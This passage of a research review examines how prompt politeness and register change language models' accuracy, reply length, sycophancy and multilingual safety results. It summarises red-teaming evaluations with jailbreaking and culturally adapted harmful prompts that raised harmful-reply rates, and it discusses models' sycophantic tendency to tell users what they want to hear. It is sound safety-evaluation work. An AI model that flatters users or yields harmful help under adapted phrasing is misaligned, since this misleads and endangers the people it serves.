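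It would also need other languages. Dobariya and Kumar, Cai and colleagues, and Meincke and colleagues all used English prompts, where courtesy is an optional addition. None of these studies tested Korean speech levels or a pair like German *du* and *Sie*. The closest evidence on accuracy where grammar forces the writer to choose a register is still Yin and colleagues' comparison of *kotaete kudasai* with *kotaete*, which used one template for each level and models from 2023. GPT-4 scored 73.2 with the polite form and 73.6 with the plain one.

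## How register changes the length, tone and quality of open answers

Many requests to language models are for explanations, advice or drafts, which have no answer key. Researchers who vary the politeness of such requests measure the length of the replies, their formality, or their score on an automatic quality scale. Length is the easiest of these to measure, but published results conflict on whether politer requests get longer or shorter replies.

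### Real requests with and without courtesy

*Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath, 2025) compared polite and non-polite versions of the same real requests. The study drew 20,000 English opening messages from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between the public and ChatGPT. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, labelled each message polite or non-polite and rewrote it in the other tone, changing as little else as possible. For example, it added "Could you please" and a question mark to "Write a critique of the Hundred cricket format".

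The researchers dropped pairs whose versions differed by more than five tokens, the word pieces that models read and write. They sent both versions of the remaining 15,961 requests to GPT-4 Turbo. Replies averaged 483 tokens for the polite versions and 496 for the non-polite ones.

This difference of 12 tokens, or about nine words, becomes 14 in the paper's headline result because of an adjustment for the length of the prompt. Across the whole set, each extra token in a prompt went with about 1.02 extra tokens in the reply. The polite prompts were two tokens longer, so the regression expected slightly longer replies to them:

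12.4 + (2.0 × 1.02) ≈ 14.4

The adjustment is debatable because the two extra tokens are mostly the polite wording. Someone who adds "please" to a request gets the 12-token difference. Both figures are small compared with the variation between requests (standard deviation 293 tokens).

Readers did not seem to find the shorter replies worse. Alavi and colleagues asked 401 people to rate a reply on a seven-point scale. The average ratings were 5.26 for polite prompts and 5.37 for non-polite ones, not a significant difference. The replies came from only 20 pairs of prompts, none of them on technical or political subjects, so the test could easily have missed a small difference.

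The rewriting itself may also have affected length. Only 21% of the original messages were polite, so GPT-4 Turbo wrote about four-fifths of the polite versions, while users wrote most of the non-polite ones. The researchers checked 100 of the dropped pairs and found that the model had mainly corrected grammar as well as changing the tone. Smaller corrections may remain in the pairs they kept. Having the model rewrite some messages without changing their tone would have shown how much of the 12-token difference comes from tidier English.

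### Why other studies find longer answers to polite prompts

In the study by Yin and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote longer English summaries as the prompts became more polite, and other experiments show the same pattern. In the July 2026 test by Kumar and Dobariya, all four models wrote longer worked answers after polite prefixes than after the rude one. The table gives average tokens per answer.

| Prefix | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
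|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 286 | 1,379 | 895 | 1,979 |
| Polite | 277 | 1,366 | 939 | 2,195 |
| Neutral | 270 | 1,216 | 800 | 1,222 |
| Rude | 223 | 1,199 | 725 | 1,652 |

Much of this probably comes from the instructions in the prefixes. The rude one forbids extra text, and the neutral one specifies "the single letter" of the right option. The very polite prefix has no instructions about length or care, but the study has no neutral prefix without such instructions to compare it with. A few very long answers can also shift these averages. Flash Lite used 10,358 tokens on one physics question after the neutral prefix, which alone adds 18 tokens to the average over 570 questions.

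In conversations, polite people may also ask more questions. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, began with 30 real chats between home cooks and an assistant. They sorted the cooks into four styles and added a rude style of their own. In 18,000 simulated conversations, a language model then played a cook in one of these styles, and one of three small open models played the assistant. The table shows how many words the assistants wrote per recipe step.

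| Style of user | DeepSeek-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-seeking (many questions, some courtesy) | 77 | 70 | 58 |
| Hyperpolite | 70 | 68 | 53 |
| Impolite | 66 | 63 | 44 |
| Polite and engaged | 50 | 53 | 38 |
| Hyperefficient ("next") | 43 | 43 | 30 |

Reply length did not follow politeness. Every model gave rude users longer replies than polite and engaged ones, although one summary sentence in the paper mistakenly says the opposite. The longest replies went to the users who asked the most varied questions. A simulated cook could ask up to two questions about each step, and one who asks two will usually get more text than one who types "next". Engagement-seeking users got 63 to 89% more words than hyperefficient ones but only 21 to 38% more separate facts, so their replies carried less information per word.

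A 2024 experiment in Korean came closer to changing only the request. It used 113 multiple-choice questions from South Korea's university entrance exam and its mock papers, each with one of five requests. In order, these were the command "choose the right answer", a version softened with *com* ("a little"), "won't you choose…?", "can you choose…?" and "it would be nice if you chose…". GPT-4 Turbo explained its choice 86% of the time after the command and every time after the last request, and its average reply grew from 336 to 467 syllables. CLOVA X, a model from the Korean company Naver, went from explaining 20% of its answers to 63%. Reply length followed no steady trend for two smaller models, Mixtral 8x7B and Solar Mini.

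Of the two larger models, GPT-4 Turbo got four fewer questions right with the last version than with the command, and CLOVA X got six more right.

All five Korean requests end in *hay* or *hayla* forms, the speech levels used with close friends and children. The experiment therefore varied how directly the writer asks, but did not compare casual and polite endings. The requests also changed grammatically, from a command to a question to a wish. "Can you choose…?" leaves more room for a fuller reply than a command to choose an answer, which calls only for a number.

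GPT-4 Turbo appears in both this experiment and the one with WildChat messages. The politest Korean request lengthened its replies by 39%, while polite wording in English shortened them by 2.5%. The difference seems more likely to come from the kind of task than from the language, though language may play some part. A model can reasonably answer an exam question with one digit or with a paragraph, so a small hint about what the user wants can change the length a lot. A request for a critique of a cricket format calls for several paragraphs with or without "please".

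### Respect and role in Japanese forms of address

Japanese speakers can also show respect by adding a suffix or title to the name of the person they address. In *The Honorific Effect*, Sato (2024) asked six models to explain the law of conservation of momentum, varying only the form of address. Every request ended in the polite *-te kudasai*. Sato sent each of the 14 forms 50 times to each model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Cohere's Command R+ and three Gemini models), for a total of 4,200 replies.

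On average, addressing the model changed the length of its reply by only 0.3% compared with no address. The effect ranged from replies 8.6% shorter for GPT-4 Turbo to 9.5% longer for GPT-3.5. These figures pool all forms of address, including the model's name alone, so they may reflect the presence of a name as much as respect.

| Form of address | Usual use | Change in length, average of six models |
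|---|---|---|
| Name + *chan* | Children, close friends | −3.7% |
| Name + *kun* (phonetic script) | Boys, younger men | −2.4% |
| Name + *kun* (Chinese character) | The same, slightly more formal | −0.2% |
| Name alone | Close friends, equals | +0.3% |
| Name + *san* | Nearly anyone | +1.4% |
| Name + *sama* (phonetic script) | Customers, official letters | +1.9% |
| Name + *sama* (Chinese character) | The same, slightly more formal | +0.9% |
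| Name + *sensei* | Teachers, doctors, lawyers | +0.6% |
| Name + *hakase* | Holders of a doctorate | +4.9% |

The two spellings of *kun* differ by 2.2 points although they are the same word, so gaps of that size between other forms are weak evidence about the effect of respect. Only *chan* and *hakase* stand out much, and we can't tell from a single physics question whether they would elsewhere.

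*Sama* only ranks the person addressed highly, while *sensei* and *hakase* also suggest what that person does. *Sensei* usually names a profession, and a model addressed as a teacher may explain more, use simpler examples or check that the student has understood, because teachers do these things. Changing "Explain this, sir" to "Explain this, Professor" in an English prompt creates the same problem, since any difference in the replies could come from the respect or from the job.

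The tone of the replies suggests that the role implied by a form of address affects at least one model. Nearly all the replies used polite *desu* and *-masu* endings, whatever the form of address. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which sometimes became more casual when Sato addressed it as *senpai* (an older student or senior colleague) or *shishō* (a master of a martial art or craft), using more exclamation marks and phrases such as "Let's learn together". If the model were only matching the user's respect, these titles should have made it more formal. It may instead have been playing the friendly older student or the eccentric master.

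Respectful address did not reliably make the physics answers more accurate either. GPT-3.5 confused the conservation of momentum with the conservation of energy in 50 replies. It made this mistake most often when Sato addressed it with the familiar *kun* in phonetic script or the respectful *sensei*, ten times with each.

### A quality score in English, Hindi and Spanish

The broadest study of open answers is by Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*. They built PLUM (Politeness Levels in Utterances, Multilingual), a collection of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. A language model drafted the prompts, and native or near-native speakers revised them. Each language has 100 prompts in each of five categories:

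| Category | Example, or its opening |
|---|---|
| Friendly | "Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works?" |
| Deferential | "I am sorry to bother you, but could you explain…" |
| Direct | "Explain quantum entanglement." |
| Challenging | "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works?" |
| Condescending | "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway." |

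GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini Pro, DeepSeek Chat and Llama 3 each answered all 1,500 prompts three times, once with no earlier conversation, once after a polite conversation and once after an impolite one. This produced 22,500 replies (1,500 × 5 × 3). Software scored each reply from 0 to 1 on eight measures, and the final quality score is the unweighted average of the eight.

| Measure | What the software computes |
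|---|---|
| Coherence | Similarity in meaning between neighbouring sentences |
| Clarity | Share of sentences that a grammar classifier accepts |
| Depth | Spread of meaning within clusters of the reply's words |
| Responsiveness | How well the reply fits the prompt, according to a classifier |
| Context retention | Similarity between the reply and earlier questions |
| Lack of toxicity | One minus a toxicity classifier's score |
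| Conciseness | Number of distinct ideas divided by length |
| Readability | Flesch formula, from sentence length and syllables per word |

None of these checks whether the reply is true.

The results support much less than the abstract claims. The abstract reports that polite prompts raise quality by up to 11%, and it recommends courteous or direct prompts in English, deferential and indirect ones in Hindi, and assertive ones in Spanish. The 11% comes from Llama 3 in English, which scored 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after an impolite one. Both scores are averaged over all five kinds of prompt, so the difference measures the effect of earlier messages, not the effect of adding "please" to a prompt.

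Mehta and colleagues tested prompt category and conversation history separately in each language:

| Language | Category of prompt | Conversation history |
|---|---|---|
| English | Not significant (p = 0.21) | Significant (p = 0.02) |
| Hindi | Not significant (p = 0.49) | Not significant (p = 0.39) |
| Spanish | Significant (p < 0.001) | Not significant (p = 0.25) |

The advice to use deferential prompts in Hindi is based on a pattern that could be due to chance. Deferential prompts scored highest for only two of the five models, Claude and Llama. The tests may also have missed real effects, because differences between the models were treated as noise. Every model answered every kind of prompt, so comparing each model's own scores across the kinds of prompt would have been more sensitive.

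Spanish is the only language where the wording of the prompt had a significant effect, and ruder prompts did better. Challenging prompts scored 0.068 higher than friendly ones, and condescending prompts scored 0.045 higher. Nearly all of the first difference comes from depth, which averages 0.08 for friendly prompts and 0.56 for challenging ones in the detailed Spanish tables. Dividing that gap by eight gives 0.060 of the 0.068. GPT-4o mini's friendly Spanish prompts without a history have an average depth of 0.000 over 100 replies. All 100 explanations can hardly have lacked depth, so a fault in how the software scaled this measure seems more likely. Depth also accounts for about two-thirds of the history effect in English.

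Differences in topic could also produce a result like this. An explanation of quantum entanglement needs longer words than tips on writing emails and probably covers a different range of ideas, so a category with more physics questions would differ in readability and depth however polite its prompts were. The categories seem to share at least some topics. The first 20 English prompts in the friendly and deferential lists cover the same subjects in the same order, and the published examples for all five categories concern quantum entanglement, but the paper does not print the other three lists. Anyone reusing PLUM should first match the prompts by topic and compare only complete sets.

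Even with matching topics, the friendly category changes more than courtesy, because some of its prompts praise the model ("I really respect your expertise") while others only ask "Could you please…". The paper also doesn't report whether the Hindi and Spanish prompts use familiar or polite words for "you".

The scores are even less suitable for comparing languages, because the toxicity classifier was trained on English comments, and the Flesch formula and the grammar classifier are also English tools. In Hindi, Claude's replies to challenging prompts without a history scored 0.29 for lack of toxicity because the classifier rated ordinary explanations as highly toxic, whereas no English average fell below 0.82.

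The published tables also contain errors. Gemini's eight English scores for condescending prompts without a history are identical to its eight for friendly prompts after a polite history. The two averages should therefore be equal, but the paper reports 0.674 and 0.635. This difference of 0.039 is larger than the average advantage of a polite history over an impolite one in English (0.030).

### Whether humble users get more agreement

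Language models are often sycophantic, meaning that they tend to tell users what they want to hear. A humble user might get more sycophancy than a blunt one if the model interprets humility as a wish for reassurance, or less if it interprets humility as openness to correction. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have changed only the deference in a prompt and counted how often the model agrees. The tag questions in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* do not isolate the effect of deference, since they explicitly invite agreement.

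Such an experiment would have to separate courtesy from doubt. The question "Sorry to bother you, I'm probably wrong, but isn't Sydney the capital of Australia?" contains both. The doubt is useful information, because people who say they are unsure are often more likely to be wrong. A model that corrects this user more readily than a confident user may be responding sensibly to the doubt and ignoring the apology.

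Japanese can vary the two separately in a short sentence. Each of these tells the listener that the answer is Sydney:

| | Stated as fact | With "I think" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | *Shidonī da.* | *Shidonī da to omou.* |
| Polite | *Shidonī desu.* | *Shidonī da to omoimasu.* |

Courtesy probably explains any change in agreement between the rows, and the expression of doubt probably explains any change between the columns. This separation is imperfect, because Japanese speakers also use *to omoimasu* to soften statements they are sure of.

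Agreement also needs to be separated from warmth. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes substantive sycophancy, in which the model's judgement shifts towards the user's, from social sycophancy, which includes excessive praise and validation. For example, "That's a very common guess, but the capital is Canberra" is warm but still corrects the user. A deferential prompt could easily make replies warmer without changing the model's judgements, and a scorer who only asks whether the reply sounds agreeable would count this as sycophancy.

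The length of a humble introduction could also affect agreement. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested how models respond when they have information about the user. With stored user profiles, agreement rose by 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, 16% for GPT-4.1 mini and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not change significantly for GPT-5.1. For some models, invented conversations unrelated to the user raised agreement about as much as the user's real ones. If a prompt that opens with two sentences of apology gets more agreement than a bare question, the cause may therefore be the extra text rather than the apology. Comparing it with a prompt that opens with two sentences about something else would help distinguish these explanations.

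## Refusals and safety scores across languages

To test a model's safety, evaluators send it requests for help it should not give, such as private data or advice on fraud, and count the replies that contain no harmful help. Many also count refusals. Developers do most of their safety training in English, so lower scores in other languages are expected. But a translated request also has a register, and no published multilingual safety test appears to have varied register separately from language.

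### A joint test in ten languages

Government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union ran a joint test of this kind in the months before February 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the design and the results. Singapore's institute led the work. The group tested two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated over 6,000 prompts for the purpose. A full set had 699 prompts:

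| Harm category | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking (attempts to override a model's instructions) | 251 |
| Privacy | 148 |
| Intellectual property | 100 |
| Violent crime | 100 |
| Non-violent crime | 100 |

Human annotators labelled whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. An acceptable reply is relevant and does not enable harm. A refusal declines the request outright and does not go on to comply. A judge model labelled the same replies, but the human label took precedence when the two disagreed.

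On average across the languages, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues call them Model A and Model B without revealing which is which. For both models, the rate in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English rate.

The models did better in English than in other languages on some kinds of prompt and worse on others, which the averages don't show. Acceptability was lowest on jailbreaking prompts, near 50% in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one model. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8% for Model A and 14% for Model B. The average gap between French and English was about 1%, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking.

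The reported results come from one run per language, after the testers compared three runs in English and two in Japanese and found them consistent enough. Some languages were tested on only part of the prompt set. The Cantonese team used 148 prompts, all on privacy and intellectual property, and the Farsi team used 248, none on jailbreaking or violent crime. The Cantonese and Japanese averages are therefore not comparable, because only the Japanese one includes the hardest category.

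### Formal Farsi and the missing rule

The Farsi team, from Canada's institute, translated its prompts with Microsoft's Bing translator and had a native speaker validate them. The translations were in formal Farsi. The team noted that native speakers might chat with a model in informal Farsi, which is substantially different, and that prompts originally written in Farsi might give different results.

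Some of the English prompts were very informal. In one published example, the user is a DJ who wants to make a "dope mashup" and complains about a musician's "stupid" team. Translating a prompt like that into formal Farsi changes both the language and the register.

The published translation rules would not have prevented this, because none of them covers register. Translators had to leave names, numerals, computer code, file paths and ciphers unchanged, and to keep technical terms in English unless they were sure of the official translation. The published examples suggest that the teams chose different registers. A Japanese prompt that casts the model as a bank's chatbot uses the plain form *da*, while a French prompt that gives the model a task uses the polite *votre* and *pouvez-vous*.

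The question in an early account of the exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), was how replies change when "the exact same prompt is translated into Japanese". No Japanese translation can be exactly the same, because the translator has to choose a politeness level.

The Malay section of the joint report comes closest to proposing a remedy. It suggests agreeing in advance on a list of verbs and nouns whose tone and connotations match across languages. One English prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin* ("copy"), which sounds more innocent. Such a list would help with "forge", but it would not cover the choice of pronoun or verb ending.

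Without a second register in at least one language, nobody can say how much of a language gap comes from register. Suppose a model gives acceptable replies to 90% of casual English prompts and 80% of formal Farsi ones. Informal Farsi might produce any of these results:

| Acceptable in informal Farsi | Gap between casual English and informal Farsi | Effect of formal wording in Farsi |
|---|---|---|
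| 80% | 10 points | None |
| 84% | 6 points | Lowers the score by 4 |
| 75% | 15 points | Raises the score by 5 |

All three rows are consistent with the evaluator's two scores. In the last row, formal wording hides a third of the problem that informal users would meet.

The size of register's effect on safety scores is unknown. On questions with right answers, ordinary courtesy rarely changes the average score by more than two points. If safety scores are about as sensitive, register could not explain a 15-point gap, but it could easily produce or cancel the 1% gap in French. Safety scores may well be more sensitive, because refusals depend partly on how a request sounds. In the study by Yin and colleagues, Llama 2 refused to answer some ordinary exam questions when the prompt contained insults.

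The models also sometimes replied in English to prompts in other languages. One did so for 62% of one set of Japanese prompts, one for more than 75% of the Telugu prompts, and Model B for 35% of the Farsi prompts. A Telugu safety score therefore partly describes English replies to Telugu prompts. Where the English and non-English labels differed, Vij and colleagues attributed over 80% of the mismatches to real differences in content rather than to the annotators. Those differences could still come from the language, the register, a mistranslation or chance variation in a single run.

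Later work has paid only a little attention to tone. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a follow-up exercise on AI agents, notes in one language section that replies were very formal and suggests adjusting the system prompt. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends reporting results separately by language, dialect, script and harm category, but its list does not include register.

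### Replies that avoid a direct no

Vij and colleagues report that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided direct rejection because speakers would find it impolite. The sections written by the language teams support this unevenly:

| Language | Evidence in the team's section |
|---|---|
| Farsi | Refusals often opened with an explanation, where English ones opened with "I cannot". Some replies only offered a legal alternative. |
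| Korean | Some refusals were not direct denials. The published example is a question about whether trademark law is fair, which the model answers in both languages. |
| French | Refusals always came with reasons. One published example opens *Je ne peux pas* ("I cannot"). |
| Japanese | The section does not discuss how refusals were worded. |
| Cantonese (not in the summary's list) | Some refusals were explicit. Other replies advised against the act or described harmless alternatives. |

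The Farsi team's observations are the most detailed, but they come from one annotator. The team tentatively suggests that the training data may reflect cultural norms under which an outright refusal seems rude. This is plausible, because a model trained on text by Farsi speakers could learn how they refuse requests. But nobody in the exercise tested this explanation, and at least three others fit the same replies.

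A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it didn't understand it. When someone asked Model B about creating malware, its English reply stressed that this was unethical, while its Farsi reply gave general information about software development and never mentioned malware. The model may have missed the key word, although a tactful person might also change the subject this way. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, found that switching from English to an African language mainly increased "deflection", meaning replies that neither gave harmful help nor explicitly refused. It attributes this to models often failing to engage with the prompt at all.

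Alternatively, English refusal training may carry over only partly to other languages. Model A's Farsi replies were mostly direct translations of its English ones, while Model B wrote its Farsi replies independently and often offered alternatives instead of refusing. Model B may have learnt Farsi politeness norms, or it may not have learnt to open a Farsi reply with "I cannot".

The formal wording of the prompts may also have affected the replies, since a formal question can lead to a longer and less direct answer. Testing informal versions of the same prompts would have shown whether the replies became blunter.

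The French example is another reason to be cautious about cultural explanations. The refusal first addresses the user with the familiar *te* and later switches to the formal *vous*. A model following French manners closely would be unlikely to mix the two in one reply to a stranger.

Whatever its cause, indirectness affects refusal rates much more than acceptability. A reply that suggests a legal alternative can be acceptable without being a refusal. For example, the Mandarin team saw a model say that an activity was illegal and suggest lawful methods without declining the request. In French, both models scored above 90% for acceptability on non-jailbreak prompts, although they refused only about 60% of requests across all tasks. A lower refusal rate in one language is therefore weak evidence that a model has poorer safeguards in that language.

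When asked about denying girls an education, the model strongly condemned the idea in English, but in Farsi it said that girls could benefit from education and only subtly disagreed with the user. Both replies counted as acceptable, but the Farsi team worried that the milder one could reinforce the belief.

Other differences were substantive. In 21 cases the English reply was acceptable and the Farsi one was not, usually because the Farsi reply was safe overall but contained an unsafe detail. A user whose neighbour was making unlicensed firearms was advised in English to avoid contact and report the activity, but in Farsi to talk to the neighbour directly.

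### Direct translation and cultural adaptation

One of the joint test's main recommendations is to adapt prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. A literal translation keeps the original names, places and laws, so a prompt in Korean may ask about a dispute in New York. Cultural adaptation replaces these with local ones and may also change how the request is phrased.

Choi, Lim and Kim (2026), in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, compared the two approaches in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. They turned English requests in 12 risk categories into 500 pairs of prompts per language, each pairing a direct translation with an adapted version. They sent these to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, EXAONE 3.5 and Gemma 3. GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply broke the policy for its category. The table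 gives the share of replies that did, averaged over the models.

| Language | Direct translation | Cultural adaptation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | +9.1 |
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | +7.9 |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | +11.8 |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | +8.5 |

Adapted prompts produced more harmful replies in all 16 pairs of language and model, with differences from 2.6 to 18.6 points and a mean of 9.3. The cause is less clear than Choi and colleagues suggest. They attribute the difference solely to cultural context, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both versions from the same English request.

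The adapted prompts may have produced more harmful replies partly because they asked for prohibited content more clearly. Choi and colleagues scored how well each prompt targeted its risk category, from 0 to 5. In Japanese, the average score for toxic language was 0.56 for directly translated prompts and 4.25 for adapted ones, and for sexual content it was 1.43 and 4.83. These categories had two of the three largest increases in harmful replies in Japanese (14.1 and 20.0 points). A prompt that barely asks for toxic language will rarely elicit it, regardless of culture. Clearer requests cannot be the whole explanation, because Thai had the largest overall increase while its average targeting score hardly changed (4.17 and 4.31).

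Register may account for another part. Experts reviewed the adapted prompts for naturalness, and making a sentence more natural may well make it more casual. The paper states no rule about politeness. In its published Korean example, the direct translation and the adaptation both end in the casual *sse cwe* ("write it for me"), so the register did not change there.

The politeness of the prompts changes between languages. The same request to write an article ends in the polite *kaite kudasai* in Japanese, is a bare command in Thai and opens with *soum* ("please") in Khmer. The rows of the table above may therefore differ in politeness as well as language.

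Adaptation also changed the style of the prompts in LoDNA, a dataset in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*). Native speakers first corrected machine translations of English safety prompts, then rewrote them to match how people in their communities naturally speak. For one set of Twi prompts, the paper lists changes to phrasing, idioms and discourse style. Comparing the corrected translations with the rewritten prompts therefore measures the combined effect of local content and local style.

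Oppong and colleagues tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found almost no combined effect. The probability that a model would produce a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent, *samahani*, averaged 1.05% for the literal translations and 1.15% for the localised prompts. Because refusals were this rare, a change of register could hardly lower them further. The measure also misses refusals worded differently, as many were in Farsi.

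The researchers also looked inside the models. In English, they took the average internal state for harmful prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones, which gives a direction, *r*(English), associated with refusal. They did the same in each other language and calculated how much of the English direction reappeared:

retained share = [*r*(English) · *r*(other)] / [*r*(English) · *r*(English)] × 100%

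A share of 100% would mean that harmful prompts shift the model as far along this direction as they do in English. Nearly all the shares were below 10%, and several were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27.3% for literal prompts and 27.7% for localised ones. Across the 12 reported pairs of model and language, the literal and localised versions differed by at most about three points. In these small models, the choice of language affected the shift far more than all the native speakers' changes did. The paper presents this as correlational evidence and warns that the measurements may be distorted because the models had difficulty processing these languages, especially Amharic.

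Larger models can show the opposite language gap. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, tested models on 670 harmful requests about national security and public safety, each in English and Korean and with an American and a Korean setting in both languages. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several developed in Korea. They consistently gave less harmful replies in Korean than in English, though moving the setting to Korea partly undid this reduction in some models.

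When Lee and colleagues rewrote the prompts as plain requests, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean than in English, but open models became less safe in Korean. They conclude that part of the apparent safety in Korean came from prompts that were specialised for English and became less effective when translated. Their design can separate the effect of a Korean setting from that of the Korean language, unlike the comparison by Choi and colleagues. However, it does not vary politeness, so the difference between English and Korean still includes the effect of whatever speech levels the translators chose.

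### False refusals and prompt wording

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and researchers can use these false refusals to compare the effect of wording with that of other choices. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on three English tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive a text is. The politeness task concerns the texts being rated, not the prompts.

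Each prompt asked how a certain kind of person, such as a Muslim or a woman, would classify the text. The researchers used 15 of these personas and nine wordings of the instruction. Trying every combination would have taken too many runs, so they drew random combinations of persona and wording for each text, which gave about 127,000 prompts.

They ranked the four influences by how much, on average, knowing which option was used changes the expected refusal rate. The model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. The next table shows the size of each influence, calculated for this report from the paper's regression coefficients. The last column is the odds of refusal under the option with the most refusals divided by the odds under the option with the fewest.

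| Influence | Options | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 16 | Over 10,000 (two models had almost no refusals at all and are left out) |
| Task | 3 | 64 |
| Persona | 15 | 15 |
| Wording | 9 | 7 |

Wording had the smallest effect of the factors compared, but it still changed the odds of refusal sevenfold. Some of that change came from rephrasing alone. The odds of refusal were about five times lower with "A [persona] would label this text as…" than with "Given a text, would a [persona] classify it as…", although the two are equally polite and leave the model equally free in how it answers. Refusal tests therefore need several wordings per register, just as accuracy tests do.

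The ranking also depends on which models and wordings the researchers included. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts and Qwen2.5 32B refused none, so the choice of model was bound to have the largest effect. The nine wordings were all neutral instructions, and wording might have ranked higher if some had been rude or deferential. However, no wording can lower the refusal rate of a model that never refuses harmless requests.

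Averaging over models hides part of the effect of wording. On the offensiveness task, Gemma 2 9B refused about 40% of prompts when it could answer freely. Its average over all nine wordings was 13%, which implies that it almost never refused when it had to answer with only a label. Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time when it could answer freely and, by the same calculation, about 94% when it had to give a label. These opposite changes partly cancel in a ranking that averages over models. An effect of register would also cancel if politeness made one model more willing to answer and another less.

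## Why politeness markers can change an answer

Experiments that only compare scores cannot show why the tone of a prompt changes an answer. Dobariya and Kumar, for example, suggest that some systems screen prompts by emotional tone and route them differently, but say they can "only conjecture" this. Four other explanations are plausible, and several may apply to the same model.

| Explanation | Prediction |
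|---|---|
| Kind of text: register recalls the texts where it usually appears | A curt command in exam style works well on exam questions |
| Speaker: register suggests who is writing | The effect shrinks when the prompt says who is writing |
| Fine-tuning: training as an assistant teaches the model to react to tone | The effect is weaker or absent in the base model |
| Extra words: courtesy lengthens the prompt or blurs the instruction | Neutral wording of the same length has the same effect, and changing French *tu* to *vous* has little |

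### The kind of text that register recalls

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a large collection of text, where a careful answer usually follows a question worded like a textbook exercise, while a joke may follow one worded like a forum post. A model could therefore answer differently depending on a prompt's register, even without any concept of courtesy.

Ersoy, Vizcarra and colleagues (2023), in *In What Languages are Generative Language Models the Most Formal?*, studied two families of base models, XGLM and BLOOM. They gave the models neutral openings such as "The" or "They", as well as the beginnings of formal and informal texts. One speaker of each language then labelled the continuations. These are the results for the larger model in each family:

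| Language | XGLM, neutral opening: % formal minus % informal | BLOOM, neutral opening: % formal minus % informal | BLOOM, formal opening: % formal | BLOOM, informal opening: % informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | +83 | +100 | 94 | 51 |
| Bengali | +33 | −3 | 74 | 92 |
| English | +8 | −13 | 28 | 94 |
| French | +32 | +14 | 26 | 67 |
| Spanish | +45 | +67 | 84 | 97 |

Both models lean heavily towards formal text mainly in Arabic and Spanish, though Ersoy and colleagues state this conclusion more generally. They trace BLOOM's Arabic result to its Arabic training data, which came mostly from a repository dominated by Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. So even a prompt with no politeness markers can lead to different registers in different languages.

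The percentages are not fully comparable across languages because the labelling rules differ. For example, everyday standard French counted as informal, which helps explain why so few French continuations were formal. The formal and informal openings also differed in more than register. The Spanish ones came from Wikipedia and rap lyrics, so a model could match their style by following the topic or genre.

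Assistants also have a default register. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare pairs of countries in English on questions such as which has "better vibes". Some prompts contained only the question, while others asked it as part of a task to write a news article, school essay, Reddit post or video script. With only the question, the models reasoned in a formal, essay-like style and hedged more than in any other setting. They used five to ten times as many contractions in the Reddit posts and video scripts.

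The setting also changed which country the models chose. For Llama 3.3 70B, choices differed significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons between settings, but in only 3 of 30 comparisons between paraphrases of the same instructions. This fits the idea that models answer differently in different kinds of text. But a request for a Reddit post also changes the audience and the apparent writer, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate these effects.

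Japanese prompts can separate the effect of courtesy from the effect of the kind of text a phrase usually appears in. The command *setsumei seyo* ("explain") is used in exam papers but is no more courteous than the casual *setsumei shite*. On exam questions, it should do at least as well as the polite *setsumei shite kudasai* if the kind of text matters, but perform more like the casual command if courtesy matters.

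### Informal-register features across languages

A register effect measured in one language is more likely to appear in another if the model represents informality similarly in both. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for such shared representations in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's internal state as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers can see which inputs activate a feature and test what happens when they strengthen or weaken it.

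The search had three steps:

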